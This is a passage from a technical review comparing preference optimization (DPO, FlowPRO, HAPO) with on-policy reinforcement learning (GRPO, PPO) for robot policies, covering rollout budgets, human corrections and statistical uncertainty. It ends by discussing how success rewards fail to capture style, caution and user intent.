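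| Task | Demonstrations only | GRPO, 128 rollouts | DPO, 128 rollouts | World-model GRPO, 128 rollouts | GRPO, 1,280 rollouts | DPO, 1,280 rollouts | World-model GRPO, 1,280 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 43.8% | 38.3% | 43.8% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| Stack three blocks | 46.9% | 52.3% | 53.9% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 64.1% |
| Three-piece assembly | 19.5% | 17.2% | 23.4% | 37.5% | 20.3% | 26.7% | 46.1% |
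| Square on a peg | 24.2% | 25.0% | 28.1% | 32.8% | 25.8% | 33.6% | 45.3% |
| Average | 33.6% | 33.2% | 37.3% | 47.1% | 37.1% | 42.4% | 57.6% |

DPO beat ordinary GRPO by about 4 points with 128 rollouts and 5 with 1,280. Each average comes from 512 trials, so chance in testing alone could shift the difference by about 6 points either way. But DPO scored higher on all four tasks at both budgets, which makes its lead more convincing. The study doesn't mention repeated training runs, so luck in training could also have contributed.

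Ordinary GRPO had little chance to learn. In its standard setting, each update used 512 rollouts, in 64 groups of eight. A budget of 128 rollouts was too small for even one update. A budget of 1,280 allowed only one or two, because the software discarded any group in which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed. Deng, Lu and colleagues note in *Prism-GRPO* that these groups are especially common early in training, when most rollouts fail.

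The team also tried updates of only eight groups, with a learning rate one-eighth as large, and reported whichever setting worked better. Each of these smaller updates needed at least 64 rollouts, so 128 rollouts allowed at most two. The resulting policy had two fewer successes in 512 trials than the policy it started from.

If 43 of 128 rollouts succeed, pairing each success with each failure gives 3,655 pairs, which DPO can train on repeatedly. DPO can therefore learn more from the 128 labels than GRPO can with two updates.

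Adding a world model reversed the order. GRPO with the world model beat DPO by almost 10 points at the smaller budget and by 15 at the larger one, and both gaps are too large to attribute to chance in the testing. GRPO had come last with 128 rollouts but came first with the same 128 once it had the world model, which suggests that its earlier result was due to too little practice rather than the GRPO update itself.

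Only the number of rollouts was equal, though. The world model had already learned from a large public collection of robot recordings, and the team trained it and the policy on 32 high-end GPUs, while DPO had no such help. The team didn't try DPO on pairs of imagined rollouts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 15 points came from the extra training on imagined rollouts and how much from replacing DPO with GRPO.

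### Changed scenes and repeated rounds

DPO's gains were also fragile. The *WMPO* team changed one feature of the scene in three of the tasks and tested the policies again without further training:

| Change | Demonstrations only | GRPO | DPO | GRPO in a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a random position | 14.1% | 15.6% | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| Grey background behind the blocks | 46.1% | 47.7% | 34.4% | 50.0% |
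| Dark wooden base for the assembly | 10.9% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 16.4% |
| Average | 23.7% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 29.6% |

Against the usual background, the DPO-trained policy stacked blocks more reliably than the original policy. Against a grey background, it succeeded in 44 of 128 trials, while the original policy succeeded in 59. The team suspects that the DPO-trained policy had learned to rely on visual details unrelated to the skill. Training repeatedly on the same small dataset could encourage this, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

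The drop with the grey background is borderline for chance in 128 trials, and chance could easily explain the average drop of about 4 points over the three tests. The world-model policy did best in every changed scene, but its success rate also fell a lot. On the assembly task, it succeeded 16.4% of the time with the wooden base, compared with 37.5% or 46.1% in the original scene, depending on its budget.

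PPO's better results on unseen objects and tables in the ManiSkill experiment came partly from the training conditions. A simulator can change the table before every attempt with no extra work, so the policy was trained on 16 tables. A team that collects 128 rollouts in one kitchen has data from only one counter, whichever algorithm it uses.

Collecting fresh pairs may not give DPO the main benefit of on-policy learning. On the block-stacking task, the *WMPO* team collected 128 new rollouts with the latest policy before each round. GRPO in the world model kept improving from round to round, but DPO didn't, which the team attributes to unstable training. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with GRAPE, whose success rose by less than two points in its second and third rounds combined. The problem may be specific to the plain DPO loss, since Wu and colleagues added terms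 to theirs that limit large changes and then trained real robots over three rounds.

### Thirty trials on a real robot

*WMPO* also compared DPO with GRPO in the world model on a real two-armed robot, which had to fit a square onto a peg with 5 millimetres of clearance. Both methods started from OpenVLA-OFT trained on 200 demonstrations and used the same 128 rollouts. In 30 trials each, the policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded 16 times (53%), the DPO policy 18 times (60%) and the GRPO policy 21 times (70%).

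So few trials leave a wide range of possible differences. The intervals below use Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two success rates:

| Comparison | Observed difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO minus demonstrations only | +7 points | −17 to +30 |
| World-model GRPO minus demonstrations only | +17 points | −8 to +38 |
| World-model GRPO minus DPO | +10 points | −14 to +32 |

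All three intervals include zero, so on this evidence alone, DPO might have helped, hurt or made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, the experiment would have needed about 350 trials of each policy, or nearly 9 hours per policy at 90 seconds a trial.

The ranking matches the simulation results, which makes it more believable than the 90 trials alone would. But the team didn't run ordinary GRPO on the real robot, so the test can't confirm that DPO beats on-policy learning from real rollouts. A developer with no simulator or world model would have to choose between those two methods.

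### Close results on LIBERO

The gap between the two approaches was much smaller when Lu and colleagues compared their PPO method with GRAPE. Both started from OpenVLA policies that had already learned the LIBERO tasks from demonstrations. The researchers tested each method in 500 trials per suite:

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84.7% | 88.4% | 79.2% | 53.7% | 76.5% |
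| GRAPE, which uses DPO | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.2% | 55.8% | 79.2% |
| PPO with a learned progress score | 90.2% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 59.8% | 81.0% |

PPO's average was 1.8 points higher. With 2,000 trials per method, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.7 to +4.3 points, so the two may be equally good here. The demonstration policy's scores match those published by OpenVLA's developers to the decimal, so some of the baseline figures may come from earlier papers rather than from tests in the same setup. PPO was still improving when training stopped after 48 GPU-hours, so a longer run might have increased the difference.

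GRAPE and PPO differed in feedback as well as algorithm. GRAPE ranked rollouts by a score combining success, stage costs and likelihood, while PPO received a success reward and the learned progress score. When Lu and colleagues removed the progress score, PPO's success on the Spatial suite fell from 90.2% to 85.8%, below GRAPE's 87.6% and only about one percentage point above the starting policy. PPO's advantage over GRAPE on that suite therefore depended on the progress score.

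Success also depended on training details. PPO's value function starts untrained, so its early predictions can push the policy in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues avoided this by training the value function for several iterations before updating the policy. Without that step, success on the Spatial suite was 80.0%, lower than before any reinforcement learning. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was 0.2%. The 1.8-point difference between PPO and DPO is small compared with these effects.

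Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *TGRPO*, discuss GRAPE as the closest earlier method but don't test it. Their variant of GRPO combines an advantage for each step with one for the whole rollout, using rewards that a language model wrote for the stages of each task. On the ten tasks of LIBERO-Object, with 50 trials per task, this variant raised OpenVLA's success rate from 86.4% to 91.0%, while PPO reached 86.6%. They say their training is two to three times as efficient as GRAPE's, but this claim is about training effort, not success.

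Their 91.0% is also probably too high, because they trained several times on each task and reported the best result. If they had made three runs per task and none had improved the policy, picking the best of three 50-trial tests for each task would still have raised the average from 86.4% to about 90%. They also tuned two settings of their own method for each task, while PPO had a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower because higher rates made it unstable. The result is weak evidence that this variant beats PPO, and it gives no reason to prefer either to DPO.

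### A small test that favours DPO

In *CrossVLA*, Liu tested DPO on all four LIBERO suites but GRPO only on the Spatial suite. GRPO raised OpenVLA's success there by 2 points, which is one extra success in the 50 trials Liu normally ran per suite. DPO's gain on the same suite was 2.7 points in one analysis and 6 in another. For DPO, Liu used about 200 pairs of action chunks per suite, generated by running the demonstration-trained policy with increasing random noise in its actions. Liu warns that the GRPO reward needed more work and that this test can't support a general comparison with DPO.

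The larger DPO results also need care, because OpenVLA started from an unusually low success rate. DPO raised its average across the four suites from 62.75% to 73.2%, but OpenVLA's developers reported 76.5% for the same kind of policy, which is higher than Liu's result after DPO. Liu attributes the difference to a setting that makes the policy choose its actions more randomly. Training that only made the policy less random might therefore have closed some of the gap.

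The 73.2% comes from 150 trials per suite with three seeds, but the seeds varied only the tests, and each suite had one training run. Test results also varied between sets of trials. Another DPO policy in the study succeeded in 62% of one set of 50 trials on the Object suite and in 75% of another 100. On the first set alone, which Liu also used to test the starting policy, that version of DPO gained less than 5 points on average over the four suites.

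Liu reports an average gain of 1.15 points for π0.5 over the published scores. But in Liu's own tests, π0.5 scored 100%, 98%, 100% and 94% on the four suites both before and after DPO. DPO therefore produced no measured improvement, though a policy that already succeeds 98% of the time has little room for one.

### Why the order changes

The number of rollouts explains much of the disagreement, and its effect is clearer in an experiment without DPO. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO in the LIBERO simulator with two rollout budgets. Their OpenVLA-OFT policy, trained on 90 other LIBERO tasks and then on one demonstration of each new task, started with an average success rate of 43.4%. About 520 rollouts per suite raised that by 4.5 percentage points to 47.9%, and about 2,570 raised it by 15.4 points to 58.8%.

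DPO gained 8.8 points from 1,280 rollouts in the *WMPO* experiment. GRPO might overtake DPO somewhere in the low thousands of rollouts, but the tasks and starting policies differ too much to say where. None of these studies ran both methods over the whole range from a hundred rollouts to several thousand.

The number of rollouts doesn't determine the gain, either. Jiang and colleagues also ran GRPO on LIBERO, with 2,500 attempts per suite, and success rose only about 4 points from 40.5%. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues' policy had first learned those 90 related tasks, so more of its groups may have contained both successes and failures. The two teams may also have tuned GRPO differently.

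The choice of on-policy algorithm also matters. The studies in which on-policy learning beat DPO without a world model used PPO, while the two in which DPO did better used GRPO. PPO's value function lets it learn from groups that GRPO discards, which could help when rollouts are scarce. But the value function needs data before it becomes useful, and Lu and colleagues observed the effect of starting with an untrained one. The *WMPO* experiment didn't include PPO, so its performance with 128 rollouts is unknown.

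In practice, which method works better depends on whether the developer has a simulator. A simulator can supply the thousands of attempts that PPO needs, restore the same starting state for every member of a GRPO group, and vary the scene between attempts. Without one, three hours of robot time yields about 128 rollouts, and with that few, DPO or a world model has worked better.

A simulator also has to include whatever the policy needs to learn. If it treats a full cup of tea as a single solid object, PPO can train on 5,000 deliveries that never include a spill. Even a set of only 128 real rollouts contains spills. A world model trained on those rollouts could reproduce some of them, but it might predict spills poorly if they happened only five or six times.

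More recent work on on-policy learning reports much higher success than the 2025 comparisons. *SRPO* rewards failed attempts for how far they got, which it estimates with features from a world model. It raised average success on LIBERO from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training steps. The 81.0% that PPO reached in the study by Lu and colleagues therefore does not show what reinforcement learning can now achieve on LIBERO. GRAPE's 79.2% does not show what preference optimization can achieve either, since both figures come from OpenVLA, a much weaker starting point than π0.5.

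### Pairs that come from task success

The table lists the experiments that include both DPO and an on-policy method. A blank cell means that the study gives no figure.

| Study | Starting policy and tasks | Feedback | Practice | Trials per policy | Training seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulated pick-and-place | The same stage reward for all methods | Unlimited simulation for PPO and GRPO, stored rollouts for DPO | | 2 | PPO beat GRPO and DPO |
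| *WMPO*, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, four MimicGen tasks | Task success | 128 or 1,280 rollouts | 512 | | DPO beat GRPO by 4 to 5 points; GRPO in a world model beat DPO by 10 to 15 |
| *WMPO*, real robot | OpenVLA-OFT, square on a peg | Task success | 128 rollouts | 30 | | GRPO in a world model 70%, DPO 60%; difference uncertain |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | GRAPE's score for DPO; success and progress for PPO | 48 GPU-hours for PPO | 2,000 | | PPO 1.8 points above DPO; difference uncertain |
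| Liu, *CrossVLA* | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | Software-made pairs for DPO; a task reward for GRPO | About 200 pairs for DPO | 50 to 150 for DPO | 1 for DPO | DPO gained 3 to 6 points, GRPO 2 |

No comparison in the table uses human rankings. In the *WMPO* experiments, every preference pair matched a success with a failure. Liu and colleagues derived their pairs from the reward that PPO used, and GRAPE's score gives by far the most weight to success. When DPO reached 42.4% and GRPO 37.1% with 1,280 rollouts, both had learned from the same kind of success labels. The difference came from how each method used the labels and how often it could reuse them.

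Most of the rows also change several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the update method. In the first row, for example, PPO had fresh rollouts and a value function, and DPO had neither. A cleaner experiment would give DPO and PPO the same new rollouts in every round and the same reward to rank or score them, then repeat this over several seeds and budgets.

These studies also judged the policies mainly by whether they finished the task. Suppose a person ranked pairs of successful tea deliveries by how little each one spilled, and DPO learned from those rankings. The robot might then spill half as much but reach the shelf as often as before, so its success rate would not reflect the improvement.

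## How do the two compare when real robots are trained in batches?

FlowPRO, a preference method published in June 2026, beat a method modelled on π\*0.6 by 4.5 points on average when its developers trained real robots in batches. In another group's simulated test, FlowPRO did worse than the same kind of method. In both experiments the policies learned from corrections as well as comparisons, and imitating the corrections often produces much of the gain. Neither experiment included PPO or GRPO.

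The preference pairs in these experiments come from an operator who notices a mistake, takes control and shows the robot what to do instead. Most comparisons with on-policy learning use pairs of successful and failed attempts.

### How one correction becomes many pairs

Wu and colleagues collect each FlowPRO pair in four steps:

1. The operator stops the robot when it makes a mistake or is about to do something dangerous, and chooses how far to rewind.
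2. The robot arms move back to their earlier position. The system stores the movement they have just undone as the rejected example.
3. A virtual-reality headset shows the camera image from that earlier moment, so that the operator can put the objects back where they were.
4. The operator steers the robot through the correct movement, which becomes the preferred example.

Rewinding moves the robot's arms back but doesn't undo a spill, so someone still has to wipe the counter and refill the cup. In a small survey, operators agreed that resetting was quick in about 56% of responses, compared with roughly 80% or more for each of the other questions, such as whether the system was easy to learn.

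The loss compares a preferred and a rejected action chunk at the same state, but the two recordings soon separate after starting from the same state. Wu and colleagues therefore construct the preferred chunk by interpolation. For a state on the failed path, the software finds the most similar point on the corrected path, based on the position and angle of the hand and the opening of the gripper. It then draws a smooth curve from the failed state onto the corrected path. Each chunk lasts one second, or 50 steps. In the preferred chunk, the first 35 steps follow the curve and the last 15 follow the operator's movement. The rejected chunk is what the robot actually did next.

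If the operator rewinds three seconds because the robot tilted the cup, the failed path has 150 steps. The software excludes starting points in the last second, when the robot may already be touching something, which leaves about 100 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily and all come from one human judgment, so they are far less informative than 100 separate corrections.

States on the corrected path have no mistake to contrast with, so the policy only imitates the operator there.

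DPO alone can make both the preferred and the rejected actions less likely, so FlowPRO's loss adds one term that keeps the policy near its reference policy and another that trains it to imitate the preferred actions.

Training runs for three rounds, and the policy from each round becomes the reference for the next. This lets the policy move further from its starting point than the reference term would allow in one round. Operators supplied 30 to 89 corrections per task in each round, or 90 to 161 per task in total. In the first round, each training batch is 80% corrections and 20% original demonstrations. In later rounds, it is 70% new corrections, 15% corrections from earlier rounds and 15% demonstrations.

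### Three rounds on four two-armed tasks

Wu and colleagues tested FlowPRO on a robot with two arms. It had to pack two cosmetics containers into a holder, cap a pen in mid-air, plug a USB lamp into a power strip held by the other arm, and put a pen in a zipped pencil case. They started from π0 and π0.5, each already fine-tuned on 298 to 773 demonstrations per task. Every figure below averages three training seeds with 100 rollouts each:

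| Base model and task | DAgger | DAgger with FlowPRO's batch mix | Advantage-conditioned | TPO | FlowPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, packaging | 88% | 90% | 94% | 92% | 99% |
| π0, pen cap | 83% | 89% | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| π0, USB | 80% | 85% | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| π0, pencil case | 83% | 89% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| π0.5, packaging | 86% | 93% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| π0.5, pen cap | 86% | 92% | 94% | 93% | 99% |
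| π0.5, USB | 82% | 89% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| π0.5, pencil case | 85% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 93% |
| Average | 84.1% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 96.0% |

FlowPRO led the best alternative by 2 to 5 points in all eight rows. Such consistent leads are hard to explain by chance, although chance could produce a 2-point lead in a single row. FlowPRO also finished fastest in every row. With π0.5, for example, it packed the cosmetics in 17 seconds, compared with 23 for the advantage-conditioned policy.

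Using comparisons doesn't explain this lead. The advantage-conditioned baseline beat TPO in five rows and lost to it in three, and their averages are almost equal. TPO here used FlowPRO's loss, including the imitation and reference terms, but applied it to whole trajectories, so the remaining 4.7 points came mainly from comparing short chunks at each state. Some may also have come from better imitation, because TPO needed so much memory that the team had to leave out part of each correction.

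All five methods in the table learned from the same human corrections, although the DAgger versions discarded the failures. The experiment therefore compares ways of using those corrections, not human preferences against task rewards. π\*0.6 normally uses a value function, trained on how attempts turned out, to label each action as better or worse than expected. Wu and colleagues left out both the value function and the task reward, and instead labelled every step of a correction or demonstration as positive and every step of a failed segment as negative. FlowPRO's own developers built the baselines.

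The same laboratory at Tencent repeated the experiment with its own base model in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026). On bottle insertion, pen capping and USB insertion, FlowPRO reached 98% to 99%, compared with 95% for the advantage-conditioned baseline and 86% to 93% for DAgger. The result holds for a third model, but this isn't an independent replication.

### What each part of the loss adds

To see which parts of the loss matter, Wu and colleagues trained several versions for one round on the packaging task. They ran 100 rollouts of each with the containers in familiar positions and 100 with them in regions that the original demonstrations had never covered:

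| Training loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowPRO loss | 94% | 91% |
| Imitation of the preferred actions only | 90% | 75% |
| Contrast and reference term, without imitation | 88% | 81% |
| DPO plus imitation, without the reference term | 87% | 70% |
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |

In familiar positions, the full loss beat imitation by 4 points, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 100 rollouts. In new positions, it beat imitation by 16 points. Wu and colleagues think the rejected actions help there because they push the policy away from nearby mistakes, which imitation never does.

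Plain DPO ruined a policy that could already do the task. During training, the implied reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100, so the policy had become much less likely to produce the movements the operator had shown. Adding imitation prevented the collapse, but DPO with imitation still did slightly worse than imitation alone. Contrast with failures helped only when the loss also limited how far training could change the policy.

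Plain DPO doesn't always fail this badly. In the *WMPO* trial on a real robot, the DPO policy did slightly better than its starting policy, but that policy wasn't a flow-matching policy like π0, and each preference pair consisted of two whole rollouts.

### A simulated test with a different order

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SimPT*, reimplemented FlowPRO and three other methods on seven simulated tasks. A motion-planning program took the place of the human operator. When a rollout failed, the simulator restored a saved state from before the failure and the program finished the task from there. All methods started from π0.5, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task, and trained on one fixed set of attempts and corrections. Each was tested in 1,400 trials:

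| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, imitating the corrections | 82.1% |
| RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, with a value function | 76.5% |
| FlowPRO | 71.9% |
| Demonstrations only | 67.3% |
| DPO plus imitation | 63.1% |

HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over, won five of the seven tasks and beat FlowPRO by 10 points on average, a gap too large to attribute to chance in testing. Wang and colleagues found, as Wu and colleagues had, that DPO with imitation scored below the policy it was meant to improve and that the reference term helped. But they found no benefit from the contrast as a whole.

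Several differences could explain the reversal. A planning program's corrections are easy to imitate because it fixes the same mistake in much the same way every time, while human operators vary more. The simulated test had only one round, so FlowPRO never received corrections for its own new mistakes. FlowPRO's interpolated movements may also suit some tasks poorly. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately.

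Unlike the Tencent baseline, Wang and colleagues' version of RECAP included a real value function. With limited data, the function's predictions fluctuated from moment to moment and produced misleading labels. Wang and colleagues smoothed the predictions and had each attempt scored by a model that hadn't trained on it. These changes raised RECAP's success at plugging in an Ethernet cable on a real robot from 18 to 24 out of 25. The measured performance of an advantage-conditioned method can therefore depend heavily on how its labels are made.

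### HAPO: labels without rewinding

An older method, HAPO, doesn't require restoring the scene. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, argue that a robot usually can't return to an earlier state to produce a matched pair. HAPO lets the operator take over and continue from that point. The software labels the last 10 actions before the takeover as undesirable and everything else as desirable, including the correction and any earlier movements that the operator allowed.

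HAPO learns from these single labels with a loss based on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method from language models that needs no pairs. If h is the log-ratio of an action and z estimates how far the policy has moved from its reference overall, training increases

λ_D × σ(h − z) for a desirable action, and λ_U × σ(z − h) for an undesirable one

An action therefore counts as favoured only if its probability has risen by more than the policy's general drift.

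The weights λ_D and λ_U address a problem with OpenVLA's action tokens. Choosing a bin next to the correct one moves the hand almost identically, but the token loss penalises it as much as choosing a bin at the far end of the range. Xia and colleagues convert the policy's tokens back into movements and measure their distance from the recorded action. They give more weight to desirable actions that the policy still gets badly wrong and to undesirable ones that it still nearly repeats.

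They tested HAPO with OpenVLA on four simulated tasks, using 50 corrected attempts per task. In a separate experiment, they changed the position, background or texture in three of the tasks and trained on 20 corrected attempts in each changed scene plus 20 old demonstrations:

| Training | Four original tasks | Changed scenes | Original scenes after training on changed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% |
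| DAgger | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Sirius, imitation that favours human actions | 39.5% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| DPO | 37.0% | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| TPO | 41.5% | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| KTO | 43.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| HAPO | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% |

HAPO scored highest in all three columns. KTO used the same kind of labels without the reweighting, so the gap between the two suggests that reweighting added 4 to 6 points. The last column shows that imitation made the policy forget some of what it knew, while HAPO did not.

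On a real robot that had to fit a square onto a peg, HAPO used 20 corrected attempts to raise success from 13 to 17 out of 20, while DAgger stayed at 13 and TPO reached 15. With so few trials, the 95% interval for HAPO's gain runs from about −7 to +44 percentage points. The evidence is stronger when results are combined from scenes with a moved peg, a new tablecloth or a different peg colour. Out of those 60 trials, the original policy succeeded in 12, DAgger in 9, TPO in 21 and HAPO in 28. Chance variation in testing could explain HAPO's lead over TPO, but not its lead over DAgger.

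HAPO and FlowPRO both report that a policy can learn more from corrections if it also learns from the mistakes before them, but their agreement is weaker than it looks because their baselines differ. Xia and colleagues made the rejected actions for DPO by adding random noise to the policy's own predictions, so that version of DPO never trained on real mistakes. Their DAgger baseline, as they describe it, imitated the whole corrected attempt, apparently including the 10 bad actions before the takeover. Wu and colleagues gave DAgger only the good half of each pair, which may be why imitation did much better in their experiment.

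### How much comes from the corrections themselves?

A correction demonstrates what to do in a state where the policy failed, so it would help even if training ignored the failure itself. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) tested training on corrections with and without the failures, using a real arm that had to plug in Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger connectors. The policy was π0.5 fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task. An operator then corrected 50 attempts, taking control for two to five seconds in each.

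Imitating those few seconds raised average success from 69% to 84.5%. The team's own method reached 90.5% without changing the policy. It trains a small model to score the operator's actions higher than the ones the policy would have chosen in the same state, then uses that score to steer each movement as the policy generates it from noise. Imitation alone achieved 15.5 of the 21.5 percentage points gained. The 6-point difference between the two methods has a 95% interval of about −1 to +13, based on 200 trials per method.

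The preference labels carried useful information, since success fell to 63.5% when Tang and colleagues randomly swapped which action in a pair was preferred. They also steered the policy with a critic trained on success and failure labels, which reached 76%. But the critic had no corrections to learn from, so its lower score doesn't show that preferences are a better signal than success.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect matched pairs without rewinding. An operator wearing a headset sees the robot's planned path drawn over the real workspace and takes over before a mistake happens. The policy keeps making predictions while the operator steers. Each unused prediction becomes the rejected chunk, and the operator's next 1.5 seconds of movement become the preferred one. Both start from exactly the same state, so the method needs no interpolation.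 In the kitchen, the operator could intervene before the cup tilted, so there would be no spill to clean up.

With only five corrected attempts per condition, this method brought a pretrained VLA to an average success rate of 76.9% on real tasks, compared with 57.8% for HG-DAgger. But the methods differed in both their loss and when the operator took over. Late corrections begin with a recovery movement, and a policy that imitates many of them may make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. Early corrections cut recovery movements about tenfold, so some of the 19-point lead may come from better demonstrations.

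The next table sets imitation of the corrections beside methods that also use the rejected actions. A blank cell means no figure is available.

| Experiment | Before corrections | Imitating corrections | Also using rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, real, eight cases | | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, real, four tasks | 69.0% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real, pretrained VLA | | 57.8% | 76.9% |
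| Xia and colleagues, simulated, four tasks | 40.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated, seven tasks | 67.3% | 82.1% | 71.9% |

Wu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, giving their imitation baseline the same corrections in the same proportions as FlowPRO. The contrast and the reference term together added 6.7 points over that baseline. The batch mix alone added 5.1 points over ordinary DAgger, nearly as much as the change of loss. Ordinary DAgger adds the corrections to the demonstrations, so the first round of the packaging task had 40 corrections among 773 demonstrations. Corrections were therefore about 5% of the recordings, compared with 80% of FlowPRO's batches.

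On a real phone-charging task in *BEE* (2026), imitation with DAgger also produced a worse policy than the one it started from, despite 20 additional attempts with an operator. A policy that imitates a handful of corrections may lose other skills. A reference term guards against this by keeping the policy close to the original, whether or not the data include failures. Some of the benefit these studies credit to learning from mistakes may therefore come from the reference term.

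None of these experiments trained a policy on the operator's rejections without the demonstrated corrections. If an operator only pressed a button whenever the cup began to tilt, the robot would learn which movements to avoid but not how to hold the cup level.

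## Which behaviours does a success reward leave open, and can comparisons settle them?

A success reward leaves open every difference between successful rollouts. Delivering a cup of tea gently earns the same reward as delivering it roughly, so the policy learns gentleness only where roughness causes failures. Comparisons can settle these differences if the rater can see them and knows which version the user wants. Researchers have some evidence of this for ways of folding clothes and for how closely a moving robot passes obstacles, but they have hardly tested human comparisons of caution on robot arms.

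### Why all successes count the same

Under a success reward of 1 or 0, a policy's expected reward is its success rate. A policy that sets a cup down softly and one that bangs it down therefore earn the same expected reward if both deliver it 90% of the time.

The reward can still encourage gentleness indirectly. If rough deliveries succeed 80% of the time and gentle ones 95%, reinforcement learning will make gentle ones more likely. This effect disappears once the robot is skilled enough to succeed equally often both ways.

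A reference penalty doesn't break the tie either. The best policy under the shared objective multiplies each rollout's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two successes y₁ and y₂ from the same starting scene get the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change:

π_best(y₁ | x) / π_best(y₂ | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)

If a third of the reference policy's successes were gentle, a third of the best policy's successes are gentle too.

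### Four successful placements

Suppose the robot shelves the cup four times from the same starting state and succeeds every time. A person then ranks videos of the four attempts, and the software turns the ranks into scores, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst.

| Placement | What the person saw | Success reward | GRPO advantage from success | Score from the ranking | GRPO advantage from the ranking |
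|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level cup, soft landing | 1 | 0 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | Soft landing, a few drops spilled | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | Hard landing, a puddle on the shelf | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | Cup swung past someone's face, then a hard landing | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

Deng and colleagues point out that a success reward does not distinguish between attempts with the same outcome. These four attempts all succeeded, so GRPO makes no update from them, and DPO has no failure to pair with a success.

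The person's ranking yields six pairs. A wins three, B wins two and loses one, C wins one and loses two, and D loses all three. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so the first DPO update pushes the four rollouts in the proportions +3, +1, −1 and −3. The GRPO advantages from the ranking have the same proportions.

The information about how the task should be done therefore comes from the ranking, not from the DPO loss. Equally spaced scores do add the assumption that each step down the ranking is equally large, whereas the person may think D is far worse than C.

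### How a preference for speed gets in

Many rewards that look like pure success rewards also favour fast rollouts. With a discount γ, a success at step T is worth γ^T at the start of the rollout. At γ = 0.99, a delivery that takes 100 steps is worth 0.37 and one that takes 150 steps is worth 0.22, so the policy learns to finish sooner.

A time limit has a cruder effect. If the limit is 60 seconds, a careful delivery that takes 65 seconds earns the same zero as a dropped cup. Amin and colleagues went further and penalised every step until the task was finished. These choices suit a factory, but they discourage caution whenever the careful way is slower. GRPO with an undiscounted final reward and a generous time limit does not have this bias.

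### Style, caution and user intent

People often use "preference" for three things that a success reward can leave open.

**Style** is how the robot does a task when several ways are acceptable. It might hold the cup by the handle or the rim, or go left or right of the kettle.

**Caution** is behaviour that reduces the chance or severity of harm, including harm that didn't happen in a given attempt. Swinging the cup past someone's face in placement D was incautious even though the cup didn't hit them.

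**User intent** is what a particular person wants from a request, including what they left unsaid. Someone who asks a robot to put "my cup" on the shelf may mean the blue one, and may want it near the edge because they can't reach far.

The same movement can belong under any of these headings. Moving slowly is a matter of style when the robot carries an empty cup and of caution when the cup is full, and it may be part of the user's intent if the user startles easily.

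A video doesn't show them equally well:

| Behaviour | What a rater can usually see | What a rater can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The grip, the route, the order of steps and the finished result | Small jerks and slight differences in speed |
| Caution | Spills, collisions and a wide berth around people | Contact force, the exact distance of a near miss, and how often the same movement would cause harm |
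| User intent | Which object the robot chose and where it put it | The reason for the request and which alternatives the user would have accepted |

Force is the clearest gap in what raters can judge by watching, because a gripper that nearly cracks a cup can look just like one that holds it lightly. A simulator can measure the force directly. Near misses are better suited to human judgment. If a way of moving hits someone once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 128 rollouts has only a 12% chance of containing a hit, but it may contain many near misses that a rater can mark down.

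The choice of rater matters more than the camera when judging whether the robot did what the user intended. A stranger who watches the robot shelve the white cup can't know that the user meant the blue one. Once somebody knows which cup the user wanted, an engineer can include that in the success check.

### High success with low satisfaction

How far apart can task success and a user's wishes be? Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a benchmark that measures them separately. It has 312 simulated tasks and 37 individual preferences in three groups:

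- Eight concern motion, such as slowing down or keeping away from the stove.
- Fourteen concern skills, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- Fifteen concern a user's profile, such as preferring dairy products or red objects.

Each rollout gets a satisfaction label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, which counts only if the robot also completes the task. Averaging these labels gives the satisfaction score. Li and colleagues gave six existing VLAs the task and the preference in writing, without training them on the preferences. The strongest was π0.5:

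| Preference group | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% |

In the first two groups, successful rollouts had an average label of one quarter. The robot almost always completed the task but mostly not in the way the user wanted, so a success reward would have corrected very little. In the user-profile group, the preference determined which object was the right one, so ignoring it also counted as failing the task.

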